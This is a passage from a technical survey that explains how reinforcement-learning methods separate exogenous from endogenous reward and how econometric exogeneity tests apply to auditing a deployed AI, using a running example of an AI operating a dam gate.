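Subtracting part of the reward speeds up learning only if what remains varies less than the whole. Dietterich and colleagues work out the condition for a simple task, estimating how well a fixed policy does from a fixed starting state. Each trial yields a total discounted reward $B = B_x + B_e$, the sum of an exogenous and an endogenous part. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average over

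$$N = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)}{\delta\epsilon^2}$$

trials is within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The variance of the whole is $\mathrm{Var}(B_x) + \mathrm{Var}(B_e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e)$. This is larger than $\mathrm{Var}(B_e)$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e).$$

The table applies the formula to two invented cases, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

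| Case | Var(Be) | Var(Bx) | Covariance | Variance of whole reward | Trials, whole reward | Trials, remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4 | 96 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Offsetting | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | 40 | 80 |

When almost all the variation comes from outside, subtraction cuts the number of trials to one twenty-fifth. In the offsetting case, it doubles the number. The agent's own results tend to be good when outside conditions are bad, so the two partly cancel in the total, and subtraction removes that cancellation. The formula gives an upper bound, so fewer trials may be enough in practice.

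Dietterich and colleagues tested the bad case in a two-variable system where $\mathrm{Var}(B_x)$ was 0.235, smaller than $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e)$ at 0.388. As the theory predicts, a learner that received the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one that received the whole reward. But learners that estimated the split from data learned about as fast as the whole-reward learner. Dietterich and colleagues think their algorithms had found previously unnoticed exogenous state. The regression may also have helped, because it subtracts whatever part of the reward moves with $x$. That part includes endogenous reward that offsets the exogenous reward, so the regression would have removed less than the true exogenous reward.

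### How much faster agents learned

In an application to mobile phone masts, Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator from five days of hourly records covering 105 cells. The agent set the signal threshold at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward fell as the share of users with low bandwidth rose. Agents that learned from the estimated endogenous reward reached their final performance in 165 steps. An ordinary learner had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

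The January 2026 version of the paper by Trimponias and Dietterich reports larger gains on artificial problems. In the 50-dimensional environment, their methods needed 40 updates of the policy. The ordinary learner had reached only about half their performance when the experiment ended after 65 updates. Extending its learning curve in a straight line suggests that it would need 132 updates, which is the basis for the paper's figure of "more than 3 times". Learning curves usually flatten, so the true ratio may be higher. The new methods required modest extra computing. The slowest of them took about 2,009 seconds, while the ordinary learner would take 2,997 seconds to catch up, by the same extrapolation.

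In the environments with several action variables, two of the algorithms beat a learner that had the true endogenous reward from the start. Trimponias and Dietterich suggest that the algorithms found additional exogenous dimensions and so removed more noise. In three of those environments, however, the algorithms overcounted the exogenous dimensions, so they probably also subtracted some reward that the agent influenced slightly, though this evidently did not hurt learning.

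In all these experiments, rewards were nonzero at almost every step. Trimponias and Dietterich expect the regression to be harder when rewards are rare, as they are at a dam that floods a few times a year.

### Replaying the same outside events

Even after subtraction, the agent is comparing results from different days. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) compares different actions on the same day. It covers problems where the only unknown is a sequence of outside inputs, such as customers' orders or requests for computing time. The agent already knows the rule by which its stock or number of free machines changes, and the reward for each outcome, so it can compute what any policy would have earned on a recorded sequence of inputs, called a trace.

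Stock control is a standard example. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* writes the rule as

$$x_{t+1} = \max(x_t + a_t - \xi_{t+1},\, 0),$$

where $x$ is the stock, $a$ the amount ordered and $\xi$ the demand. Suppose a shop starts with nothing, earns £4 on each item sold and pays £1 for each item left overnight. The table replays three days of demand under two ordering policies.

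| Day | Demand | Order 3 a day: sold / left | Order 5 a day: sold / left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 3 |

Ordering three a day earns £34 and ordering five earns £41. Demand was the same in both cases, so the whole £7 difference comes from the orders. If the shop had tried ordering five in a quiet stretch, with demand of 1, 1 and 2, it would have lost £7 and might have concluded that the larger order was a bad idea.

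A replay of this kind answers a counterfactual question about particular days. Answering such a question generally requires assumptions that cannot be tested with data. The shop does not need them here, because the trace contains all the randomness and the shop knows the equation. In structural causal model terms, the shop has observed the noise variables, so it does not have to infer them.

The replay is wrong if the actions alter the sequence. Suppose customers who find an empty shelf on day 1 shop elsewhere on day 3. With orders of five, demand on day 3 would have been higher than six, but the replay keeps it at six and so undervalues the larger order. If a full shelf on day 1 led people to stock up, demand on day 3 would have been lower, and the replay would overvalue the larger order. The same problem arises in replays of language-model agents that react to one another. Even when actions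 don't change demand, they can change the recorded trace. If the shop recorded sales and not demand, its records for day 1 under the smaller order show three items, and nobody can learn from replaying them that five customers came.

Sometimes an analyst can repair the model. A large trader's sales push down the price, so a recorded price series is not valid for every trading policy. Maran and colleagues cite earlier work by Almgren and Chriss showing that, under mild assumptions, one can keep the price series unchanged and account for the trader's effect on the market in the reward. Maran and colleagues also discuss a reservoir whose net inflow is only approximately exogenous. Evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can change with the water level and therefore with how the gate is operated. They argue that the assumption is sound if the reservoir has nearly vertical walls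 and loses little water to evaporation compared with the inflow from its rivers.

### Learning from hindsight

A trace also lets the agent compute the best possible sequence of actions for those particular events. Sinclair and colleagues use this in their method, hindsight learning. For each state in a trace, a planner that can see the rest of the trace computes how much the agent could still earn after each available action. A neural network then learns to choose the action for which this amount is highest on average over many traces, so that in use it can choose actions from past events alone.

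Sinclair and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind. If the wind is from the east (49% probability), route 1 takes 100 units of time on average and route 2 takes 1. If it is from the west, they take 50 and 51. Route 2 is 48 units faster on average. An ordinary learner tries each route many times, while a hindsight learner calculates both durations for every wind it has recorded.

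Paired comparison adds no precision in this example because, going by those averages, the wind that slows one route speeds up the other. Comparing both routes on 100 recorded winds is exactly as precise as sailing each route 50 times, although it spares the sailor 50 trips on the slow one. Pairing adds precision when outside events push both results in the same direction, as a busy week does for both of the shop's policies. Sinclair and colleagues say that this is the typical case.

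Hindsight also introduces a bias. Suppose an agent can either take £6 or play a game in which it calls a coin toss and wins £10 if it is right. The game is worth £5 on average. A planner that can see the toss always calls it correctly, so it values the game at £10 and teaches the agent to turn down the £6. The planner's overestimate for an action is $Q^\dagger - Q^*$, its value for the action minus the true value. This is £5 for the game and nothing for the £6. Sinclair and colleagues define hindsight bias as the overestimate for the action the planner values most minus the overestimate for the truly best action. They prove that the total reward lost is at most the sum of this bias over the states the agent visits, so an equal overestimate for every action would do no harm. For some resource problems, the total loss stays below a constant however long the task lasts, but they construct other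 problems in which it grows in proportion to the task's length.

They tested the method in a simulation that assigned virtual machines, which are customers' rented shares of a computer, to 80 physical machines, using real requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The table shows how many physical machines each method saved on average, compared with a standard rule that puts each request where it leaves the least unused capacity.

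| Method | Physical machines saved |
|---|---|
| Upper bound, with full knowledge of future requests | 4.96 |
| Hindsight learning, two versions | 4.33 and 3.71 |
| Policy gradient with a hindsight baseline | −0.06 |
| Three ordinary reinforcement learning methods | −0.50 to −0.64 |

In another test on five real clusters over 44 days, hindsight learning did better on all five than the rule already in use, and the gain was statistically significant on three. The savings ranged from 0.02 to 3.2 machines. Ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than the existing rule on four of the five clusters.

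The policy-gradient method in the table comes from Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*. A policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if the later return $G$ exceeded some reference number $b$, and less likely if it fell short. Reinforcement learning researchers call this number a baseline, but it is only a prediction, not an alternative course of events. Usually $b$ depends on the state $s$. Mao and colleagues let it depend on the later outside inputs $\xi$ as well, so that each update is proportional to

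$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(G - b(s,\xi)\big).$$

If a storm on Thursday floods the town, the AI then compares Monday's decision with what usually happens in weeks that have such a storm. The extra term does not bias learning. The agent's choice carries no information about $\xi$ once we know $s$, so the average contribution of $b$ is

$$b(s,\xi) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = b(s,\xi)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0,$$

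because probabilities always add up to one. If the actions influenced $\xi$, this step would fail and $b$ could cancel part of their real effect.

An input-dependent baseline avoids hindsight bias and doesn't require the agent to know how the system works. In the test by Sinclair and colleagues, it improved on ordinary reinforcement learning but removed too little noise to beat the simple rule. Hindsight learning has some bias but much less noise, which makes it a good choice when the system's equations are known and data are scarce.

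### Learning without deliberate exploration

Most reinforcement learning agents must explore, which means trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out to be better. Two papers from 2026 prove that an agent doesn't need to explore if outside inputs are the only unknown. The AI at the dam sees the day's rain whatever it does with the gate, so it learns about the rain equally fast under every policy, and it can calculate what each gate setting would do.

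The papers measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps compared with the best policy. Maran and colleagues study an agent that estimates how the exogenous variables change, computes the policy that would be best if the estimate were right, and follows it. They prove that the main term of its regret grows no faster than $H^2\sqrt{S_x K}$, ignoring logarithms, where $S_x$ is the number of possible exogenous states. For a standard exploring algorithm, the bound is $H^2\sqrt{S_x S_e A K}$, where $S_e$ is the number of endogenous states and $A$ the number of actions. For a reservoir with 100 water levels and 10 gate settings, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{S_x K}$ on some problem of this kind, so worst-case regret still grows with the number of exogenous states.

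In a simulated taxi task with random traffic jams, their agent found the best policy within a few episodes, while the exploring algorithm took thousands to do about as well. The comparison is somewhat uneven because their agent knew from the start how the taxi moves, and the exploring algorithm had to learn it.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* analyses nearly the same algorithm and obtains a looser bound, proportional to $S_x$ rather than its square root. It mainly adds an algorithm for continuous stock levels and orders. The regret does not depend on the number of possible stock levels or orders, provided the way the agent approximates values meets certain conditions.

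The paper also proves that if the rule for the endogenous state or the reward is unknown, then for every agent that never explores there is some problem on which its average loss per episode never shrinks. An AI that did not know what its gate does might open it once, see a flood, and never open it again. The same can happen if actions change the outside inputs in an unknown way, because the agent can learn about that effect only by trying other actions.

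### Using later information

Often nobody has a list of outside inputs or the system's equations, only a record of what the agent observed afterwards. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues use that record to separate skill from luck in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They compare each return with the return expected from the state and a summary $\Phi$ of later observations. The summary must carry no information about the action beyond what the state gives. The comparison then does not bias learning, for the same reason that an input-dependent baseline does not.

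Suppose an inspector measures the debris in the channel after each heavy-rain day at the dam, and the amount does not depend on whether the gate was open. The AI opens the gate on 90% of these days and receives a reward of −1 for a flood. The table is consistent with the flood rates of 30% with the gate open and 50% with it closed.

| Debris | Share of days | Flood if open | Flood if closed | Expected reward | Credit for opening | Credit for closing |
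|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 50% | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20% | No | Yes | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Heavy | 30% | Yes | Yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the debris reading, the expected reward on every heavy-rain day is −0.32, so opening the gate gets a credit of −0.68 if the town floods, even when it would have flooded anyway. With the reading, the action gets credit or blame only on days when it made a difference. Each action's average credit is the same with or without the reading, and the average for opening is 0.2 higher than for closing, which is the true difference in flood rates. The debris readings also provide evidence, missing from the original flood records, of what would have happened on a particular day with the gate in the other position.

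Without the condition on $\Phi$, the summary could include the flood. The expected return would then equal the actual return, and no action would receive credit. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train the summary to help predict the return, but penalise it if another network can use it to predict the action. Debris would be an unsuitable summary if opening the gate washed branches into the channel, because part of the gate's effect would then count as luck.

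Statistical independence between $\Phi$ and the agent's action is enough for learning but not for judging a single event. The field in the earlier example floods on half of all days whichever way the gate points. Its flooding is statistically independent of the gate, so it could serve as $\Phi$, and every action would then receive a credit of zero. That is right on average, but on any given day the gate's position determined whether the field flooded. An auditor using such credits as evidence about one event needs grounds for believing that the action did not affect $\Phi$ at all.

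### Whether the action mattered in this situation

An agent can also save effort by finding out where its actions matter. A robot arm can move a cup when it is touching the cup, and has no immediate effect on it from the other side of the table. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with causal action influence:

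$$C_j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s).$$

Causal action influence is the mutual information between the action and the next value of variable $j$ in a given state $s$. It is zero if every action leads to the same probabilities for that variable. Tests for exogenous variables average over states, so a variable that the agent can affect only in rare situations may look unaffected. Causal action influence identifies those situations. Seitzer and colleagues use it to direct a robot's exploration towards them and to make the robot learn more often from past experiences in which it had influence.

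When the dam's gate is set at random, its influence on flooding is about 0.03 bits on a heavy-rain day and 0.01 bits on a light-rain day. The settings have to be random, as in the tests for exogenous variables, because if the AI always opened the gate in heavy rain, the influence measured from its own choices would be zero on the days when the gate matters most.

The measure has no direction, so a high value could mean that the agent can prevent floods or that it can cause them. It also describes what the agent could have changed, not what it did change. A robot whose gripper is touching a cup has a high influence on the cup, even if the cup then falls because somebody bumped the table.

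## What can econometric tests of exogeneity show?

Opening the gate lowers the chance of a flood by 2.4 percentage points on average, but someone who had only the dam's log of gate positions and floods would probably conclude that the AI is dangerous. The town floods on 21.4% of the days when the gate is open and 1.4% of the days when it is closed, so opening the gate seems to add 20 points. The table applies the dam's percentages to 10,000 days.

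| Rain | Gate | Days | Floods | Flood rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Open | 1,800 | 540 | 30% |
| Heavy | Closed | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Light | Open | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Light | Closed | 7,200 | 0 | 0% |

The gate was open on 2,600 days, with 556 floods, and closed on 7,400 days, with 100 floods. The confounder is rain. Heavy rain fell on 69% of the open-gate days and only 3% of the closed-gate days, so the simple comparison mostly compares wet days with dry ones. To remove the effect of rain, we compare open with closed on days with the same rain, and weight each comparison by the share of all days it represents:

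$$0.2 \times (30 - 50) + 0.8 \times (2 - 0) = -2.4 \text{ points}.$$

This works because the log includes the rain and rain is the only confounder. An analyst of a real system rarely knows that there are no other confounders. Econometricians have developed several tests for this situation, and each can detect some errors if the analyst makes another assumption.

### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

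Engle and colleagues distinguished three kinds of exogeneity in 1983, each suited to a different use of a model. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, start from the same formal step, which splits the joint probability of an outcome $y$ and an explanatory variable $z$ into two factors:

$$P(y_t, z_t \mid \text{past}) = P(y_t \mid z_t, \text{past};\, \phi_1)\; P(z_t \mid \text{past};\, \phi_2).$$

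If $y$ is flooding and $z$ is the gate position, then $\phi_1$ contains the flood rate for each position and $\phi_2$ describes how the AI sets the gate.

The gate is **weakly exogenous** for some quantity if $\phi_1$ alone determines that quantity and the value of $\phi_2$ places no restriction on $\phi_1$. An analyst can then ignore how the AI chooses and estimate the quantity from the flood equation without losing information.

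**Strong exogeneity** also requires that past floods don't help to predict the gate's position once we know its past positions. When it holds, an analyst can forecast next month's floods from a planned schedule of gate positions. If the AI changes its behaviour after a flood, the schedule will be wrong from the first flood onwards.

**Super exogeneity** requires weak exogeneity and also requires that $\phi_1$ stays the same when somebody changes $\phi_2$. An analyst needs super exogeneity to predict what would happen under a new policy, for example if the town replaced the AI. Hendry and Santos note that a claim of super exogeneity always concerns a particular class of changes, because no system stays the same under every possible change.

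A variable can be weakly exogenous for parameters that don't measure its causal effect. In the log without rain, the flood rates of 21.4% and 1.4% don't restrict how often the AI opens the gate, so the gate is weakly exogenous for those two rates. But the difference between them is not the gate's effect. The gate is not weakly exogenous for the true effect of −2.4 points, because nobody can calculate that effect from the two rates.

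Pearl shows how much the definition depends on notation. For any two yes-or-no variables, a textbook version of the definition can make either no variable or every variable exogenous, depending on how we describe the same probabilities. Pearl asked many econometricians how to tell whether a variable is super exogenous, given a complete model. Some answered that the concept no longer plays any role, and others that it is important but would take volumes to explain. Pearl's own answer is that super exogeneity is the absence of confounding, which anyone can check by looking at the causal model. This is much clearer than the original definition, but it helps only someone who already has the causal model.

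### Prediction without influence

A variable "Granger-causes" another, in a definition named after the econometrician Clive Granger, if its past values help to predict the other variable beyond what that variable's own past already predicts. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, write the absence of Granger causality from $Z$ to $Y$ as

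$$Y_t \perp (Z_{t-1}, Z_{t-2}) \mid (Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2}, W_t),$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and $W$ stands for any other recorded variables.

The test that Trimponias and Dietterich use to find exogenous state variables is $I(X';[E,A]\mid X)=0$, which is equivalent to

$$X' \perp [E,A] \mid X.$$

The next value of $X$ corresponds to $Y_t$, its present value to $Y$'s past, and the rest of the state and the action to $Z$. This correspondence, inferred from the two formulas, suggests that the reinforcement-learning test is a one-step test of Granger causality. If so, econometricians' warnings about Granger causality also apply to algorithms such as GRDS and SRAS that search with this test.

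White and Pettenuzzo state the main warning in two propositions. Both use conditional exogeneity, which means that $Z$ is independent of the unmodelled shocks to $Y$ given the recorded variables. If this condition holds, $Z$ Granger-causes $Y$ exactly when it has a direct causal effect on $Y$. If $Z$ has no direct causal effect on $Y$, it Granger-causes $Y$ exactly when the condition fails. A positive result alone therefore can't show whether $Z$ influences $Y$ or the log lacks an important variable.

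Suppose the AI at the dam receives an accurate forecast of the next day's rain each evening. It opens the gate on 90% of evenings when heavy rain is forecast and on 10% of the others. Rain on one day is unrelated to rain on the next, and nobody logs the forecast. Heavy rain then follows 69% of the evenings when the AI opens the gate and 3% of those when it doesn't. The squared correlation between the gate and the next day's rain is 0.53, about ten times the threshold of 0.05 that Trimponias and Dietterich normally use, so the test would wrongly classify the rain as not exogenous.

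Adding the forecast to the log as part of $W$ solves the problem, because among evenings with the same forecast, the gate's position gives no further information about the rain. White and Pettenuzzo note that $W$ can even include later measurements, if earlier actions and outcomes don't affect them. The next day's air pressure would qualify, but the river level wouldn't, because the gate changes it.

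This error is easy to notice because gates don't cause rain. It is harder to notice if a trading AI reacts to a news service that is missing from the log. The AI's purchases would predict price rises, and an investigator might accuse it of moving the market.

White and Pettenuzzo also exclude the case in which the recorded variables completely determine $Z$. This is the case of the AI with a fixed rule, where Trimponias and Dietterich's test wrongly classifies everything as exogenous.

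### Using gate faults as an instrument

Suppose the log doesn't include the rain either. The gate's motor sometimes fails at random, which holds the gate shut for a day whatever the AI decides. This fault is an instrument, because it changes the gate's position and affects flooding in no other way.

On days without a fault, the AI opens the gate 26% of the time and the town floods 6.56% of the time. On days with a fault, the gate is never open and the town floods 10% of the time. The faults therefore change the flood rate by 3.44 points by changing the gate on 26% of days, and dividing one by the other gives the effect of opening on the days that changed:

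$$\frac{6.56\% - 10\%}{26\% - 0\%} = -13.2 \text{ points}.$$

This is much larger than −2.4 because a fault makes no difference on days when the AI would have kept the gate closed anyway. It provides information only about days when the AI would have opened the gate, and heavy rain falls on 18 out of every 26 of those:

$$\tfrac{18}{26}\times(-20) + \tfrac{8}{26}\times 2 = -13.2.$$

On the remaining 74% of days, nearly all of which have light rain, opening the gate would raise the chance of a flood by 1.4 percentage points on average. The average effect of opening it over all days is −2.4 points. The −13.2 figure measures what the AI's decisions to open the gate achieved, while −2.4 is the figure to use when choosing between a gate that is always open and one that is always closed.

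We can use the log to check that faults change the gate's position, but not that they are unrelated to other causes of flooding, and small violations can change the estimate a lot. If faults are rare but twice as likely in heavy rain, then a third of fault days have heavy rain, the flood rate on fault days is 16.7%, and the estimate becomes −39 points. If faults are random but set off an alarm that brings a crew with sandbags, and the crew reduces flooding on those days from 10% to 7%, then the estimate is −1.7 points and misses most of the gate's benefit.

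### Comparing a regression with an instrument

The Durbin–Wu–Hausman test checks whether an explanatory variable is correlated with the disturbance, which contains everything the equation leaves out. The null hypothesis is that it isn't. The analyst estimates the effect twice, by ordinary regression and with an instrument. If the null hypothesis is true, both estimates should be close to the same number, and the regression is more precise. If it is false, only the instrument still gives a trustworthy answer, provided that the instrument is valid. For a single effect, the test statistic is

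$$H = \frac{(b_{IV}-b_{OLS})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b_{IV})-\mathrm{Var}(b_{OLS})},$$

where $b_{IV}$ is the instrument's estimate and $b_{OLS}$ the regression's. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level if $H$ exceeds 3.84.

When the log doesn't record rain, the regression estimates an effect of about +20 points, while using the faults as an instrument gives −13. With ten years of records and faults on 5% of days, the standard error of the instrument's estimate is about 9 points. The gap of 33 points is about four standard errors, so the test easily rejects exogeneity. If the faults are a valid instrument, the analyst learns that +20 is wrong, even though the instrument's estimate is too imprecise to show by itself that opening the gate helps.

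A rejection can also occur without any confounding. Suppose the analyst finds the rain records and obtains the adjusted estimate of −2.4. That estimate and the instrumental estimate of −13.2 are both correct, but they average over different days, so with enough data the test would reject again. An analyst who took this as evidence of a second confounder would be wrong. The analyst can check by repeating the comparison separately for each kind of rain. Both methods then give −20 on heavy-rain days and +2 on light-rain days.

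Dhrymes criticises the test on related grounds. It doesn't test a specific hypothesis about a parameter, so its results are difficult to interpret. In systems of several equations, the results also depend on the model and are often unreliable.

If the test doesn't reject, the variable may be exogenous or the instrument may provide too little information. With faults on 1% of days instead of 5%, ten years would contain about 37 fault days. The standard error would rise to 19 points, and the same 33-point gap would usually not be significant. An auditor might then report that the test found no evidence of confounding, even though confounding reverses the sign of the effect in the log. Doko and Dufour (2017) study how these tests behave in small samples, including when instruments are weak, and apply them to the effects of trade on growth and of education on earnings.

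### Comparing instruments with one another

An analyst with one instrument and one action can't test whether the instrument is valid, because the estimation method makes the instrument uncorrelated with the residuals even if it is correlated with the disturbance. With a spare instrument, the analyst can use the Sargan–Hansen test, whose null hypothesis is that all the instruments are uncorrelated with the disturbance. The analyst estimates the effect using all the instruments together, calculates the residuals, and regresses them on the instruments. In the simplest version, if the null hypothesis is true, the number of observations times the share of variation explained by this regression follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of spare instruments.

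For example, suppose power cuts also hold the gate shut, but occur only in heavy rain, and the flood rate on those days is 50%. Using power cuts alone as the instrument gives an effect of −167 percentage points, which is impossible for a change in probability. If power cuts and the random motor faults were both used as instruments, the test would reject. It wouldn't show which instrument was invalid, although here the impossible estimate does.

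The next table shows a rejection that would mislead. The gate can now fail at random in a second way, by jamming open.

| Random failure | Gate open: with failure / without | Flood rate: with failure / without | Estimated effect of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor fault, gate held shut | 0% / 26% | 10.0% / 6.56% | −13.2 points |
| Jam, gate held open | 100% / 26% | 7.6% / 6.56% | +1.4 points |

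Both instruments are valid, but their estimates differ, so the test rejects given enough data. Motor faults measure the effect on days when the AI would have opened the gate, and jams measure it on days when the AI would have kept it closed. Weighting the two estimates by 26% and 74% gives −2.4, the average over all days. An analyst who discarded one instrument because of the rejection could no longer calculate that average.

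The test can also pass when every instrument is invalid. If motor faults and sensor faults both hold the gate shut and both set off the alarm that brings the sandbag crew, they give the same wrong estimate of −1.7, so the test detects no problem. Instruments that would be invalid for different reasons provide a better check than several versions of the same instrument.

### When the policy changes

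In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under the next, because people act on what they expect a policy to be and change their behaviour when it changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, residents below the dam might put out sandbags on wet mornings because they know the AI usually opens the gate in heavy rain. If the town installed a system that rarely opened it, they might stop. The flood rate for an open gate in heavy rain would then rise above 30%, and predictions based on the old log would be too optimistic.

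White and Pettenuzzo avoid the problem by assuming that the public's behaviour in each period can depend on the policymaker's earlier actions but not on its action in that same period. They prove that, in their model, the equation for the outcome stays the same after a policy change if and only if this assumption holds. They argue that the assumption is plausible because the public is a mixture of people with different aims and knowledge, while a policymaker can study how the public responds. The assumption is reasonable for a central bank but less so for an AI whose users can see and respond to its actions immediately.

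Even when the critique doesn't apply, records of a controlled system can hide its background dynamics. White and Pettenuzzo show this with a rule that adjusts an instrument of policy in proportion to changes in the outcome, as some central banks adjust interest rates to inflation. Suppose that, without any change in the gate, each extra centimetre by which the reservoir rises today leads to a further rise of 0.8 cm tomorrow. The AI opens the gate one notch wider for each centimetre of rise, and each notch reduces the next day's rise by 0.5 cm. The log shows a further rise of only

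$$0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 \text{ cm}.$$

Anyone who took 0.3 as the reservoir's natural behaviour would underestimate the danger of switching the AI off. If the AI follows its rule exactly, every centimetre of rise recorded in the log has a corresponding notch, so no regression can estimate 0.8 and −0.5 separately.

Econometricians test whether an equation survives policy changes by looking at what happened when policies did change. Hendry and Santos describe the reasoning behind a test that Engle and Hendry published in 1993. In simplified form, the equation for the outcome is

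$$y_t = \mu + (\beta-\gamma)\,m_t + \gamma z_t + e_t.$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect the analyst wants to estimate, $\gamma$ is the regression slope, $m_t$ is the expected value of $z$ at time $t$, and $e_t$ is an error term. If $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, the term with $m_t$ disappears, and a change in the policy behind $z$ has no separate effect on the outcome equation. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ differ, a change in $m_t$ shifts the equation.

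The null hypothesis is that $z$ is super exogenous. Engle and Hendry modelled how $z$ behaves over time and added measures of its changing average and variance to the outcome equation. If those measures help to explain $y$, the test rejects the null hypothesis. Hendry and Santos automate the search for changes, so the analyst doesn't need to know in advance when the policy changed. Their program adds a separate indicator for every observation to the equation for $z$, in batches, and keeps only the statistically significant ones. It then tests whether these matter in the outcome equation.

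Suppose an update makes the AI open the gate on 60% of heavy-rain days and 30% of light-rain days. Floods now follow 11.3% of open-gate days and 6.3% of closed-gate days, so the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5. With enough data, the test would reject super exogeneity for the equation without rain. If the equation includes rain, its four flood rates, one for each combination of rain and gate position, don't change.

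Hendry and Santos give three reasons why super exogeneity may fail: the regression slope may have changed while the true effect stayed constant, the variable may not have been weakly exogenous, or the true effect may itself depend on the policy. Rejecting super exogeneity doesn't show which of these is the reason. The rejection may also have nothing to do with the AI, for example if engineers dredged the river in the week of the update.

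The test can pass because nothing important changed during the period the log covers. It can also miss large changes. Hendry and Santos simulated two related variables over 100 periods and changed the equations after period 75. In one version, they changed every coefficient drastically but kept the long-run averages the same. A standard test for breaks, run at the 1% significance level, detected the change in less than 13% of cases. When they changed only the intercepts, by five times the standard deviation of the noise, the averages shifted and the test detected the change almost every time, even if it lasted a single period. They therefore designed their own test to detect shifts in averages.

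An AI's behaviour can change a great deal without such a shift. If the update had made the AI open the gate on 50% of heavy-rain days and 20% of light-rain days, the gate would still have opened on 26% of all days. A search for changes in how often the gate opens would find nothing, even though the gap in flood rates would fall from 20 points to 6. Auditors of AI systems have an advantage over economists here, because developers usually know when they updated a model. An auditor who has those dates can compare the flood rates before and after each update.

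### What the data cannot settle

Two dams could have logs of gate positions and floods that give exactly the same probabilities. At the first, the AI opens the gate on a random 26% of days, and opening it raises the chance of a flood from 1.4% to 21.4%. The second is the dam in the table, where opening the gate lowers the average chance of a flood by 2.4 points, but floods are more common on days when the gate is open because of rain. No test that uses only these logs can tell the dams apart, however many years they cover.

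This is why Pearl objects to relying on probabilities alone. Econometricians have long debated the point. According to Leamer (1985), the Cowles group, economists and statisticians who worked on these problems around 1950, concluded that causal inference requires a model and prior ideas about which way causes run. Christopher Sims's work on money and income later challenged that conclusion. White and Pettenuzzo's propositions support the Cowles view, because a test of Granger causality is a test of causation only if the analyst first assumes conditional exogeneity.

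Recording more variables can make an assumption more believable, but the data alone can't show that no unrecorded confounder remains or that an instrument affects the outcome only through the action. The Hausman test assumes the latter, and the Sargan–Hansen test can check one instrument only by relying on another. The data also can't show that a relationship will hold under a policy nobody has tried. These assumptions need evidence from outside the log, such as the AI's code, a list of everything it receives as input, and engineers' knowledge of what a motor fault causes.

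Randomising some actions removes the need for some exogeneity tests. If a random number sets the gate's position on certain days, no confounder, known or unknown, can influence both the gate and the floods on those days. The flood rate would be 7.6% with the gate open and 10% with it closed, and an analyst could estimate that difference of −2.4 percentage points without any record of the rain. Randomisation also creates days on which the gate doesn't respond to the water level as usual, so an analyst could separate the reservoir's natural 0.8 from the gate's −0.5. If an AI or an operator sometimes overrides the random choice, that choice can still serve as an instrument, provided that it affects flooding only through the gate.

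Measuring a small effect can still take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points at the usual 5% significance level, the town would need about 4,400 randomised days, or 12 years. On heavy-rain days the effect is 20 points, so about 180 randomised days would be enough, and the town has that many heavy-rain days in two and a half years. Recording the rain is therefore useful even in an experiment that doesn't need it to avoid bias. But the AI already chooses well in heavy rain, and replacing its choices with random ones on those 180 days would cause about 14 extra floods.

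An experiment on a small share of days also leaves the AI's usual behaviour almost unchanged. Residents would still expect the gate to open in heavy rain and would still put out their sandbags, so the results would not show how they would behave if the AI rarely opened it. To learn that, the town would have to randomise whole policies, each for long enough that people notice and adapt.

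## How can an outside auditor measure what a deployed AI changed?

By randomising whole policies, the town could compare its floods with the AI in charge of the gate and its floods under something else. An auditor of a deployed AI usually wants the same comparison. The target is

$$\text{policy effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\pi_{AI})] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\pi_{alt})],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\pi_{AI}$ the deployed policy and $\pi_{alt}$ a named alternative. The dam's percentages give a different effect for each alternative.

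| Alternative to the AI | Flood rate under the AI | Flood rate under the alternative | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate always shut | 6.56% | 10% | −3.44 points |
| Gate always open | 6.56% | 7.6% | −1.04 points |
| Open in heavy rain, shut in light rain | 6.56% | 6% | +0.56 points |

The AI controlling the gate prevents floods compared with a gate that never moves, but causes floods compared with a simple rule that any operator could follow. For a chatbot, the comparison might be with an older version, a rival's chatbot, a human adviser or nothing.

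An auditor's options for estimating what would have happened without the AI depend mostly on access. A developer can switch the AI off for some users, while an outsider may have only a few test accounts or published statistics.

### Leaving some users out at random

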